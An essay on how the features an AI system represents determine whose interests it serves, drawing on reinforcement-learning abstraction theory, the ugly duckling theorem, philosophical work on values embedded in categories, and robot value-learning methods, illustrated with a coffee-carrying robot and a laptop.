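# Whose abstraction counts when an AI decides which features of a situation are relevant

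## What an abstraction is and why no choice of features is neutral

In computer science, an abstraction is a description of a situation that keeps some of its properties and drops the rest. Every artificial system that acts on the world relies on one. A camera delivers millions of pixel values a second, and a program that treated each arrangement of pixels as a new situation would never encounter the same situation twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. Engineers, or the learning algorithms they set up, therefore determine what the description contains. A self-driving car may register a pedestrian but not her clothes, and a program that describes photographs to blind people may mention a dog but not its breed. Whether an omission does harm depends on who relies on the description and what they need it for. Two people can need different descriptions of the same scene, which raises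 the question of whose concerns should determine what an AI system represents.

In this research, a state is a full description of a situation at one moment, as far as a model can represent it. A feature is one measurable property of a state, such as the distance to a laptop. An abstraction, in the strict sense, is a rule that treats different states as the same if they have the same values for the features it keeps. A reward function scores states or courses of action by how good they are for someone, and a weight is a number that sets how much one feature counts in that score.

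The simplest reward function is a weighted sum. In *What's a good ontology?*, the blogger srconstantin (2015) gives the example of standing a few yards from a lion, which activates the concepts "tan", "lion" and "danger". A person's score for the situation is the sum of each concept's activation multiplied by the value that person puts on it. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a system can represent. A concept missing from the ontology adds nothing to the score, however strongly anyone feels about it.

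### A robot, a coffee and a laptop

Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup of coffee across a room and can take one of two routes. One is 4 m long and passes over an open laptop. The other is 6 m long and goes around it. Ruth, who owns the laptop, scores a route as minus its length in metres, with a further 10 points off if the cup passes over the laptop. Omar, who just wants his coffee, scores a route as minus its length.

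| Route | Length | Over the laptop | Ruth's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 m | yes | −14 | −4 |
| Around | 6 m | no | −6 | −6 |

If the robot represents only length, with a negative weight, it takes the direct route. Omar gets his best possible result. Ruth gets −14, which is 8 points worse than the −6 she could have had.

An engineer who hears Ruth's complaint might try to adjust the one weight available. Making it more negative changes nothing, because 4 m is still less than 6 m. Setting it to zero makes the robot pick at random, so Ruth loses 4 points on average and Omar loses 1. A positive weight sends the robot around the laptop and gives Ruth her −6, but Omar then loses 2 points on every cup. It also makes the robot favor longer routes in general. If there is a third route through the hall, 9 m long, the robot will take it, and both Ruth and Omar will be worse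 off than if it had gone around the table.

The repair fails even for Ruth alone once the laptop can move. On a day when she has put it away, the direct route is worth −4 to her and the detour −6, so she prefers the direct one. But the robot's input is still just the lengths, 4 and 6, so it makes the same choice as before. Always going direct leaves her 8 points worse off on laptop days, and always taking the detour leaves her 2 points worse off on the others. No formula that takes only length as its input can choose the better route on both kinds of day.

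Adding a second feature, "passes over the laptop", solves this. Ruth's weights are then −1 and −10 and Omar's are −1 and 0, and the robot can serve either of them if it can identify which one it is serving. Its estimate of Ruth's laptop weight doesn't need to be accurate. Any value below −2 sends the robot around the laptop, so estimates of −3 and −300 lead to the same route. In this example, leaving out the feature causes a problem that estimating its weight badly often doesn't.

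### Sufficiency depends on the person

The difference between Ruth and Omar has a precise form. Write φ for an abstraction, so that φ(s) is the simplified description of state s, and R for a person's reward function. The abstraction is sufficient for that person if, for all states s and s′,

φ(s) = φ(s′) implies R(s) = R(s′).

An abstraction is sufficient for a person if it never merges two states that the person would score differently. If each completed route is a state, the length-only abstraction gives the same description, "4 m", to a direct route over the laptop and a direct route over a bare table. Omar scores both routes at −4, while Ruth scores the first at −14 and the second at −4. The abstraction is therefore sufficient for Omar but not for Ruth, and calling it "sufficient" is incomplete without specifying for whom.

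If an abstraction merges two different states, some possible reward function scores those states differently, and the abstraction is insufficient for a person with that reward function. Only a description that drops nothing is sufficient for every possible person, so in that sense no choice of features is neutral. This doesn't show that any actual person has such a reward function, and a robot that ignores the position of a single grain of dust wrongs nobody. The result matters when a real person, like Ruth, scores the merged states differently.

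An abstraction can also lead to good conduct without being sufficient. One that rounded lengths to the nearest half metre would merge routes that Ruth scores slightly differently, but it would almost always lead to the route she prefers. Theorists of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, have therefore sorted abstractions by how much they preserve. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) sets out the classification that Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman published in 2006. The classification refers to policies, which are rules that pick an action in each state, and to the values of actions. An action's value is the total reward to expect from taking it and then following some policy.

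| Type | Two states may share a description only if | Does planning on the simplified states still find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| φ-model | each action brings the same immediate reward and the same chances of reaching each abstract state | yes |
| φ-Qπ | each action has the same value under every policy | yes |
| φ-Q* | each action has the same value under the best policy | yes |
| φ-a* | the best action is the same and has the same value | yes |
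| φ-π* | the best action is the same | not always |

The conditions loosen from top to bottom, so any abstraction that meets one also meets all those below it. The last row is the least obvious. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman built a small grid world with four variables (two coordinates, a colour and a counter). The φ-Q* rule kept both coordinates and the colour, and the φ-a* rule kept only the coordinates. The φ-π* rule kept a single coordinate, but standard planning with that coordinate alone produced a policy that was not optimal in the full world.

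Every condition in the table depends on reward, value or the best action, all of which come from a reward function. An abstraction that satisfies every condition under Omar's reward function may therefore satisfy none under Ruth's. Textbook examples don't show this because each contains only one reward function. Abel describes an agent in a wide hallway that has to reach the exit at the far end. Its sideways position doesn't affect the task, so an abstraction can drop that coordinate and shrink a grid of N by M cells to M rows. But for someone who has to repaint one of the hallway's walls, the sideways position is the feature that matters.

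In Abel's formal treatment, the reward of an abstract state is a weighted average over the states it merges. If Ruth's laptop is on the table one day in ten, the abstract state "4 m" gets a reward of 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−14) = −5. That is higher than −6, so the robot always takes the direct route. But no actual day is worth −5 to Ruth. Most are worth −4 and a few are worth −14, and the average hides the fact that the extra harm falls on the days when the laptop is out. If the robot learned from Ruth's own ratings, she would look erratic, because its data would show her rating the same 4 m route sometimes at −4 and sometimes at −14. More practice would not help, since, as Abel observes, a system cannot learn a good policy that it cannot represent.

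An obvious remedy is to keep every feature that matters to anyone, but the number of abstract states grows quickly as features are added. Walsh and colleagues use this kind of rule for tasks. A system that has learned several tasks and is about to face a new one keeps any feature that was relevant in at least one of them. They call the rule "safe", and the same rule would work for people. But ten yes/no features make 1,024 abstract states and twenty make more than a million, and the system needs experience to learn what to do in them. Somebody has to decide where to stop adding features, which again raises the question of whose features count.

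### The ugly duckling theorem

We cannot choose features neutrally just by grouping the states that resemble each other most and letting the groups determine the features. The physicist Satosi Watanabe published a proof of this in 1965. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because, on a purely logical count, a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, derives the count in general form. The coffee routes illustrate it with two yes/no attributes, whether a route is short and whether it passes over the laptop. Together they make four kinds of route. A predicate is anything that is true or false of a route given those attributes, so each predicate corresponds to the set of kinds it applies to. "Short" applies to two kinds, and "short or over the laptop" applies to three. Since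 each of the four kinds can be in the set or out of it, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that applies to every route and one that applies to none.

Any two different kinds share exactly 4 of the 16 predicates. The set for a shared predicate must contain both kinds, and each of the other two may be in or out, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. A short route over the laptop therefore shares 4 predicates with a short route clear of it, and also 4 with a long route clear of it, which differs from the first in both respects. With n kinds there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Bartlett (2015), in a monograph on how biologists define species, also counts the predicates that both things lack, and so gets 8 of 16 for every pair instead of Blumson's 4.

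The natural response is that some of these predicates are silly. Opposite routes come out alike partly because they share the predicate "short and over the laptop, or else long and clear of it", which no sensible person would count as a resemblance. Blumson examines several ways of trimming the list and finds that many fail. If only predicates that are true of some actual thing count, any two things still share as many as before. If only the most specific predicates count, one for each kind, no two kinds share any. Blumson instead keeps all the predicates and weights them by naturalness or importance. Philosophers disagree about which of the two the weights reflect. David Lewis took them to reflect something objective, while Nelson Goodman thought importance shifted with context and interest.

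Even a sensible list of predicates doesn't settle the disagreement between Ruth and Omar. If the list contains only "short", "long", "over the laptop" and "clear", and each counts equally, a short route over the laptop shares one predicate with a short, clear route and one with a long route over the laptop. Omar would group it with the short, clear route, and Ruth would group it with the long one. Counting the predicates equally gives a route's length the same weight as whether it passes over the laptop, but neither Ruth nor Omar thinks the two are equally important.

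Watanabe wrote, in a passage Bartlett quotes, that "this weighting has an extra-logical origin". Bartlett goes further and argues that picking out a property at all means treating it as more important than the countless others one might have noticed. In the early 1970s he had pressed the theorem on colleagues while consulting for a project to have computers find patterns in environmental data without anyone specifying beforehand what would count as a pattern. One participant answered, "Well, we'll do it anyway!" To some extent people have since done it, because clustering programs now find groups that nobody described in advance, but someone still supplies the weights by choosing the measurements and the formula for the distance between two data points.

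### Whether prediction could supply the weights

The theorem shows that the weights come from outside logic, but not that they come from anyone's values. They might come from the world, if features are weighted by how well they predict other things. Zack M. Davis makes a case of this kind in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Dolphins have fins and streamlined bodies, as fish do, so classing them as "water-dwellers" leads to correct predictions about both traits. But someone who also predicts that dolphins lay eggs, because 97% of known fish species do, will be wrong however they prefer to use the word "fish".

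Davis concedes that values may determine which dimensions a person attends to, but he insists that the clusters found along those dimensions depend on the world. He compares a political map that shows no mountains with a geographical map that omits Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there. The political map serves a different purpose, while the geographical map is false. This seems right, and it limits what follows from the ugly duckling theorem. Omar doesn't need a map of laptops, but if he has one, it can't show the laptop on the shelf when it is on the table.

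However, the concession covers everything that Ruth and Omar disagree about, since they can agree on every prediction. Suppose both believe that a cup carried over the laptop spills once in a thousand trips and that a spill would ruin the laptop. Their scores still differ because the laptop is Ruth's, and a better forecast would not resolve the disagreement.

The features a robot needs for prediction can also differ from the features that matter to people. If its designers train it to predict travel time and battery use, and the laptop affects neither, then a perfect predictor can leave the laptop out. If they train it to predict the next camera image, the laptop stays in, along with the wood grain and the shadow of the lamp, and its share of the training signal depends on how many pixels it fills. Neither target weights the laptop by its worth to Ruth. Prediction also needs some prior preference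 among predicates. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) groups his duckling with Goodman's "grue", a made-up colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, but the two words lead to different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. Some researchers do hold that the world favours certain abstractions for almost any observer. This claim matters most where a person depends on an AI system's own reports.

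### Where a feature can drop out

The robot has had one abstraction so far, but real systems use several in a row. A perception pipeline is the series of steps from raw sensor data, through detection and labelling, to the description on which a system acts. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline whose steps are easy to see. Software turns a camera image into a list of labelled objects, which in the paper's simulated world come from 29 object types and 81 colours and textures. The language model GPT-4 receives a task, such as fetching something that holds water, and answers yes or no to whether each type or colour is relevant. An image editor then blanks out everything except the relevant objects, and the robot's policy learns from the masked image alone.

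The method produced abstractions similar to those people designed by hand, in a fraction of the time. Peng and colleagues note that the policy fails if the abstraction lacks a feature the task needs, and that the robot needs more demonstrations to learn if the abstraction includes unnecessary ones. In their experiments, the simulator supplied perfect labels, which made the early steps easier. Three of the researchers decided which objects fitted each request in the test tasks. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it means that relevance was defined by their judgement. In one variant, a person can review the proposed features and add or remove some before training begins.

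In Ruth's house the laptop could drop out at any of five points:

1. At the sensor. The camera sits too low to take in the top of the table, and no later step receives any trace of the laptop.
2. In the label set. The camera records the laptop, but the detection software has labels only for "table", "cup" and "person", and the laptop becomes part of the table.
3. In feature selection. The software outputs "laptop", and an engineer or a language model strikes it from the list because the task is to bring coffee.
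4. In the reward. The feature reaches the part of the robot that plans the route, where its weight is zero.
5. In the report. The log that Ruth reads afterwards contains "coffee delivered, 4 m", with no mention of what the cup passed over.

The order matters because no later step can separate what an earlier one has merged. If two states produce the same camera image, they also produce the same labels, features and score. A loss at any of the first four points looks the same from the outside, because the cup travels over the laptop each time, but the repairs differ. A zero weight takes a moment to change, while a missing label may require new training data and a badly placed camera may require a new bracket. If the laptop feature had disappeared two steps earlier, Ruth could set its weight to −1,000 and the robot would still take the same route.

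Different people usually control these points. A manufacturer places the camera, whoever compiled the training data chose the labels, and a software team decides which features to pass on. If the product has a settings page, Ruth controls some of the weights. Only a loss in the report leaves the robot's route on that trip unchanged. It still affects later trips, because Ruth complains only about what she knows of, and a log that gives only the distance gives her no reason to complain until the coffee spills.

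## Whether categories carry values, in the case of a former believer

In the coffee example, Ruth's reward function came first, and an abstraction was good for her to the extent that it served that function. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, argues that the two are harder to separate in people. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, sincerely kept the religious law, and later became an atheist. Masha now lives a secular life, and her feelings have changed along with her opinions. She sees no point in the rule that separates meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" She also still divides days at sunset and sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week.

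Aronowitz, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, holds that Masha, a former believer, has secular values but also still values parts of her former life, because the old values survive in the categories she plans with. Most people would probably say that she has only the secular values and a few leftover habits. If Aronowitz is right, a complete record of how a person scores outcomes leaves out some of what the person cares about.

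### How a question sets the problem

Most everyday choices come without a list of options, unlike textbook puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, a standard case in decision theory in which a person may take one box or two. Someone planning tomorrow might ask "should I work or relax?" or "should I stay home or go somewhere?", and each question leads to different further ones, such as whether she is too tired to write well. She may know what jai alai is and never ask herself whether to play it. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013) therefore defines an option as a mental representation of something a person could do, so someone can have the option of seeing Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow even if the museum will be closed.

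Aronowitz calls the resulting set of possibilities a state space. This abstraction groups possible actions as well as states of the world, and it determines which problem a person is solving. Two friends playing tic-tac-toe can be solving different problems. The experienced player may track the board and the overall score, because people take more risks when they are ahead. The novice may also watch her opponent's face for a wince. They will play differently even if they want to win equally badly.

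The same thing can happen at dinner. Suppose Masha would enjoy four possible dinners as follows, on a scale of 0 to 10.

| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | lamb curry, 9 | boiled chicken, 2 | 5.5 |
| Dairy | chilli paneer, 5 | macaroni cheese, 8 | 6.5 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | |

If she first asks "meat or dairy?" and judges each answer by the average score of its dinners, she chooses dairy and then macaroni cheese, the better dairy dinner, which scores 8. If she first asks "spicy or mild?", she chooses spicy and then lamb curry, which scores 9. Her scores for the four dinners are the same either way, so someone who knew only those scores would predict lamb curry every time and be wrong whenever she began with the old question.

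So rewards alone don't determine what a person does, but this doesn't yet show that Masha's categories are part of her values. Beliefs also affect what people do, and a belief about tomorrow's weather isn't a value. Masha's question could likewise belong to her beliefs about the world, and those beliefs could be out of date.

### What a distinction is worth

The rival view puts all of a person's values in the rewards. In its simplest version, which Aronowitz argues against, to value something is to experience reward when it is present or when one takes part in states connected with its well-being. Masha values her sister if she finds it rewarding when her sister is happy. Ordering an ice cream brings little reward in itself, but it has value because it leads to the ice cream. How a person divides up the possibilities is then a matter of convenience, and we can work out the best division from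 the rewards and probabilities by asking how much each distinction is worth.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study that *Nature* published the following year, give this idea a formula. They call a simplified picture of a task a construal, c, and define its value of representation as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here π_c is the best plan a person can make by treating the construal as the whole truth, U is how well that plan does in the real world, and C is the mental effort the construal takes, measured by the number of things it includes. A plan that works in the construal can still fail in the real world. A person whose construal includes the coffee table but not the couch can make a perfect plan for pulling the table across the room, and then back into the couch while doing it.

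We can apply the formula to Masha's question. Suppose that when she was observant, she would have lost 20 points by mixing meat and dairy, and that without the question she would have mixed them at one dinner in four. Asking it then saved her an average of 5 points per dinner. If keeping it in mind took away 1 point, its net value was 4. Now that she doesn't mind mixing them, the question saves her nothing, and its net value is −1. A person who derived her categories from scratch using her current values would drop it.

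Aronowitz accepts this account for some artificial agents. She imagines three machines in the same hedge mazes, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear the paths. The trimmer has to represent the height and length of the hedges, the navigator needs only a floor plan, and the clearer needs the location and weight of each obstacle. An observer who saw only these representations could guess which machine had which goal. But the designer chose each representation to suit a goal already fixed, so the representations reflect the machines' values without adding to them. The observer could also guess wrong, because the same division may be the best one for many combinations of rewards and expectations. "Meat or dairy?" would suit a cook who keeps kosher, but also one whose guests include a vegetarian and someone with a milk allergy.

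### People in mazes

Ho and colleagues tested whether people's construals follow the formula. In their first experiment, people moved a blue circle through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, each with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles. After each maze, participants rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers calculated the value of every possible subset of obstacles. They subtracted one point for each step to the goal and one for each obstacle in the construal, so an obstacle was worth including only if ignoring it would add more than about one step.

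The 161 people whose data the team analysed tended to be aware of the obstacles that the formula picked out. The result was the same for a second group of 162, who had to plan before moving because the obstacles disappeared after the first step. A third experiment, with 156 people, used obstacles that mattered to the choice of route but lay far from the best route. Half of the participants then saw two positions and had to say which one had held an obstacle. They remembered the relevant obstacles better, even though their route had not passed close to them.

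People might remember such obstacles because of how they look or because of the walk itself. To check, the team tested two new groups who did not have to plan. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting to catch a red dot, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along routes that earlier participants had taken. The formula still helped explain the planners' memories after the team accounted for what these groups remembered. In two more experiments, with 167 and 179 people, participants could see an obstacle only by uncovering it with the mouse, and they tended to uncover the ones the formula rated higher. The planning experiments included 825 people in all.

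This is good evidence that people fit their picture of a task to their goal. It supports the rival view in cases where the goal is new and everybody shares it. But the experimenters set the goal and the mazes kept changing, so participants had no earlier commitments about the obstacles. Masha's case depends on what happens when people had the categories before they had the goal.

There is also some doubt about whether people calculate anything like the formula. Ho and colleagues offer it as a standard of good performance, not a description of the mental steps. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out a paradox in treating it as a description of those steps. To know exactly what a simplification is worth, a person would have to simulate the full task, and searching for the best simplification would take more effort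 than planning with everything included. In their alternative, a person imagines moving along a path, looks a little way ahead, and adds an obstacle to the mental model only when the imagined path is about to hit it. When they reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data, their model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour in the two mouse experiments at 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the original model. For memory, the two models were almost level, at 0.95 and 0.93.

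If Chen and colleagues are right, what a person represents depends partly on which path they imagine first. They may never represent an obstacle that matters to the best route if they started by imagining a different one. Masha's opening question could have the same effect, since once she has settled on dairy she never considers the lamb curry.

People can also include a distinction in their mental representation because of where it is. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that people were more aware of an obstacle when they were aware of its nearest neighbours, even if the obstacle was irrelevant to the route. The formula doesn't predict this. The effect varied considerably between people and was close to absent in some. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes a different task, in which 70 people investigated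 what the properties of flasks caused and chose how finely to observe the results. Over time, they came to favour the medium level, which was sufficient for the task. But they chose the fine level, which gave more detail than they needed, in 38% of their decisions.

### Where else divisions come from

Aronowitz answers the rival view by arguing that human divisions have sources other than current rewards. She draws on research into event segmentation, the way people break a stream of experience into separate events. People largely agree on where one event ends and the next begins, and many boundaries follow general features such as moving from indoors to outdoors. Some depend on language. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often cover the whole movement with one verb. In a 2018 study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, French participants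 watching videos were also more likely than German participants to press a key to mark a new event when the direction changed.

Aronowitz adds a practical reason for old categories to last. Someone who rebuilt her categories each time her values shifted would have to keep translating what she had already learned into the new ones, and the work would be wasted if her values shifted back. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that has looked for past values in people's present categories. She infers that they persist there, based on findings that people store event boundaries in memory and that stored memories don't always change when new information arrives.

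The closest experiments are probably those in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023). In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho describes mazes whose blocks had notches. At first the notches were useless and people ignored them. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people still treated the blocks as solid. Across two studies, with 377 and 294 adults, a model that penalized both detail and switching between representations explained people's good and bad choices.

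A defender of the rival view can add a penalty for changing categories to the formula and say that Masha keeps her old question because changing it is too much trouble. But the formula then needs her previous categories as an input, and those came from values she no longer holds, so her current rewards no longer suffice to derive the division. The penalty would also have to be very large. If a better question would gain her one point per dinner and getting used to it would take 30 points of effort, she would recover that effort in a month, so it seems more likely that she never makes the comparison.

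For Aronowitz, the rival view fails if two conditions hold. How a person divides up a situation must show something substantial about what she values, given her circumstances, and it must have some intelligible source other than her current rewards. The research on event boundaries supports the second condition much better than the first. A French speaker who marks a new event when someone turns a corner learned to do so from her language, but this shows almost nothing about what she values. Masha meets both conditions, but she is invented. Aronowitz's best real example may be the philosopher Charles Mills's account of white ignorance, a pattern of inattention in which white people fail to register the situation of non-white people and its history. This pattern has a social origin and suggests something about whose interests people take seriously. But the evidence for it is qualitative, and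 nobody has measured it the way Ho and colleagues measured awareness of obstacles.

### Agents without limits

Aronowitz says that her argument does not apply to ideal agents. One reason lies in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of a broad possibility is the average value of the specific ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × V(w).

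If Masha thinks the two meat dinners equally likely, then "I eat meat" is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. If she divided the lamb curry into curry before sunset and curry after it, the weighted average would still be 5.5. This property, called partition invariance, means that no way of dividing the possibilities changes the value of any of them.

In Leonard Savage's theory, which keeps acts and states of the world apart and gives each state a fixed probability, the recommended act can depend on how the states are divided. Suppose passing an exam is worth 10 points to a student and studying subtracts 2. If she divides the states into "I pass" and "I fail", not studying is worth 2 points more in both, so she shouldn't study. If she divides them into "the exam is easy", when she would pass anyway, and "the exam is hard", when she would pass only by studying, and thinks them equally likely, studying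 has an expected value of 8 and not studying has one of 5. A follower of Savage would reject the first division because studying affects whether she passes. But that means finding a suitable division before using the theory.

Masha's opening question can still do harm, despite Jeffrey's result. She values "meat" at 5.5 and "spicy" at 7 whichever question she asks first, and both figures are correct. She goes wrong because she compares two averages and never compares the lamb curry with the macaroni cheese. An agent with unlimited time would rate all four dinners and choose the curry.

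This limit is awkward for Aronowitz. If Masha had unlimited time and a perfect memory, her old question would no longer affect what she ate, and whatever value it carried would presumably disappear too, even though she hadn't changed her mind about anything. Someone who thinks the question is only a tool would expect this. Aronowitz can answer that she is describing how creatures with limited minds value things, and that a theory of human values needn't fit creatures without those limits.

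### Using a distinction and valuing it

Serving Masha a beef lasagne could test whether she values the old distinction or merely uses it. If she merely uses it, she may never think of cooking lasagne, but she will eat it as readily as any other dish she likes as much. If she values the distinction, she should hesitate, or give something up to have another dish.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with a similar ambiguity. Someone who walks across a patch of ice may not mind the risk, or may have overlooked the ice when planning her route. The study uses Ho and colleagues' account of construals to model the person and infer from her behaviour what she ignores. A warning sign would also help to separate the two explanations, as the lasagne does for Masha, because it should change the route of someone who overlooked the ice but not of someone who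 doesn't mind it.

Psychologists could run a version of this test on real people. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues report nine experiments with 3,972 people on how options come to mind. In one, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every food they had thought of. The analysis included 185 people. Of the foods they listed, 66% scored above the midpoint for how much the person liked them in general, but only 49% for how well they suited that evening. Morris and colleagues conclude that people think of options that have been good in the past, then choose among them by what is good now.

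The same method would work with people who have left a religion that restricts what they eat. Researchers could ask them to list dinners from memory, then have them choose from a menu, and compare them with people of similar tastes who grew up without the restrictions. Suppose the former believers rarely listed a cheeseburger but ordered one from the menu as often as the comparison group did. That would show that values they had given up still affected which options they considered, and suggest that they no longer valued the distinction itself. The dental experiment can't show this, because its participants still liked the foods that came to mind and had to give them up for only one evening.

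Aronowitz would probably not accept the menu as decisive. She already describes Masha's choices and feelings as secular, so Masha would eat the lasagne, but she claims that some of Masha's values lie outside her choices and feelings. She appeals to the philosopher Seidman, who holds that caring about someone is partly a matter of attending to them. This is plausible when attention is missing. A father who would do anything for his daughter when asked, but never thinks of her when he plans his weekends, cares about her less than he believes. It is less plausible when attention is left over from an earlier life. A retired burglar may still notice which windows are open without wanting to climb through them. Attention may be necessary for caring but not sufficient, and Masha has kept only the attention.

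Aronowitz's other main example fits her view better. Hamza wants to buy whichever windows are best for birds. He sorts them into single-pane and double-pane and buys double-pane, which are slightly safer on average. He knows the coating matters more but doesn't consider it when he plans. On the rival view, Hamza values birds fully and should correct his categories. Aronowitz says that if he consistently fails this way, he is ambivalent about birds and could resolve the conflict by changing either his categories or his explicit values. His response to a reminder would help show which description fits. If someone asks him "coated or uncoated?" once and he uses the distinction from then on, he made a mistake. If he needs the same reminder every time he buys something that affects birds, it is harder to believe that he cares about them as much as he says.

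Her view also implies that new categories can give a person a reason to change what he values. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with his brother, who knows all about them, that he starts to plan with his brother's categories. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to care about birds, because it is better, other things being equal, for his explicit values and his categories to fit together. She admits she isn't sure whether this is intuitive. By the same reasoning, someone who had picked up the categories of a racist workplace would have some reason to become a racist. Aronowitz allows that we can criticise categories for where they came from, which would let us tell him to drop them instead. But if the source of the categories decides whether they give someone a reason to change his values, Zaid's reason to care about birds comes from what his brother knows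 about them, and he would have that reason even if he had never started using his brother's categories.

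## A household robot learning what each user cares about

Masha got her categories from her upbringing, while a household robot gets its first ones from its manufacturer. But its users may care about things the manufacturer never listed. Value learning means trying to infer what people care about from their behaviour, choices or words. For a robot that carries coffee, this includes learning that Ruth wants the cup kept away from her laptop, even if nobody gave the robot a feature for laptops.

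Many older methods start from a fixed list of features and learn only how much weight to give each one. Between 2024 and 2026, overlapping teams, mostly at MIT, published methods that learn the features too, with a language model suggesting what might matter. These methods make it much easier to tell a robot about a missing feature. But the robot still starts from the features a language model predicts people usually care about, and a user who cares about different ones has to correct it.

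### One demonstration, many explanations

A common way to teach a robot is by demonstration, in which a person guides its arm through a task or steers it by remote control. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot then looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour was a good choice. The reward is usually a weighted sum, R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ), where τ is a route, Φ(τ) is the list of its feature values and θ is the list of weights. If the features are unknown as well, the robot has to find the most probable pair given the demonstrations D:

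(Φ\*, θ\*) = argmax p(Φ, θ | D).

To calculate this probability, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose good routes but sometimes make mistakes, so the chance that someone chooses a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose Ruth demonstrates one trip while her laptop is on the table. She takes the 6 m detour, which happens to pass a window, instead of the 4 m route over the laptop. At least three pairs of features and weights explain her choice equally well.

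| Features and weights | Direct route | Detour | Probability of the detour | Best route once the laptop is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length −1, over the laptop −10 | −14 | −6 | 99.97% | direct |
| length +4 | 16 | 24 | 99.97% | detour |
| length −1, past the window +10 | −4 | 4 | 99.97% | detour |

Each pair scores the detour 8 points higher, so the robot can't tell from the demonstration which pair is right, and a hundred more demonstrations with the laptop in the same place wouldn't help. A trip with the laptop put away would be evidence against the pair that rewards length and the pair that rewards the window, because Ruth would go direct and each pair gives that a probability of only 0.03%. But she might still be avoiding laptops, all electronics or anything silver. The robot needs either more varied demonstrations or some prior idea of what people tend to care about. *Masked IRL*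 (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which one demonstration with a coffee mug could mean that the robot should stay near the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or move in curves.

Demonstrations are also ambiguous because people don't attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and so carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or cares but wasn't paying attention to it. The paper's model multiplies the weight of each feature, which represents how much the person cares about it, by the attention she gave it, and only the product affects her behaviour. A laptop weight of −10 with an attention of 0.1 therefore produces the same demonstrations as a weight of −1 with full attention.

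The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after just watching the robot. Before the robot asks, a language model narrows the candidates to features it rates as relevant to the task. This saves people from pointless questions, but it also means the robot won't ask about a concern the language model rates as unlikely.

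### When robot and person represent different things

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) calls the underlying problem representation misalignment. A person thinks about a task using features φ_H, while the robot uses features φ_R. Ruth chooses her route using φ_H, but the robot interprets her choice as if she had used φ_R. If φ_R contains only route length, the robot can only conclude from her detour that she likes long routes or made a mistake.

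Bobu and colleagues propose a measure of how well the two match:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R).

The first part measures the total error across situations when the best linear formula F reconstructs the person's features from the robot's. The second part adds a penalty of λ for each feature the robot has, because irrelevant features can lead to false conclusions like the one about the window. Adding a laptop feature improves the match if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than λ. The designer sets λ, and a high value removes features that make a difference in only a few situations, even if those situations matter a great deal to someone. The match is also defined using one person's φ_H, so, like sufficiency, it depends on the person.

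After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues concluded that representations with more structure match people better but always require more human effort. A robot that learns directly from camera images needs many demonstrations, and one that works from a list of features needs someone to write the list. Language models are appealing here because they can write the list with little human effort.

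Before a robot can repair its list of features, it has to notice that one is missing. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) proposes that it check how well any weighting of its current features can explain what the person did. If none fits, a feature may be missing, the person may have made a mistake, or the robot may have the right feature but have learned it badly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a way to tell a badly learned feature from a missing one and repair each differently. If a robot recognises Ruth's laptop only when the lid is open, it can improve the feature by generating variations on the data it already has, but if it has no laptop feature, it has to ask her for new data.

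### From the instruction to the unspoken preference

In language-guided abstraction (LGA), a 2024 method, GPT-4 chooses the relevant features from the instruction alone. When Peng and colleagues had 18 people edit GPT-4's lists, robots trained on the edited lists did about as well as those trained on the originals. But when an obstacle mattered, the instruction named it, as in "sweep the block without touching the pan". Ruth just says "bring me the coffee", which gives GPT-4 little indication that the laptop matters.

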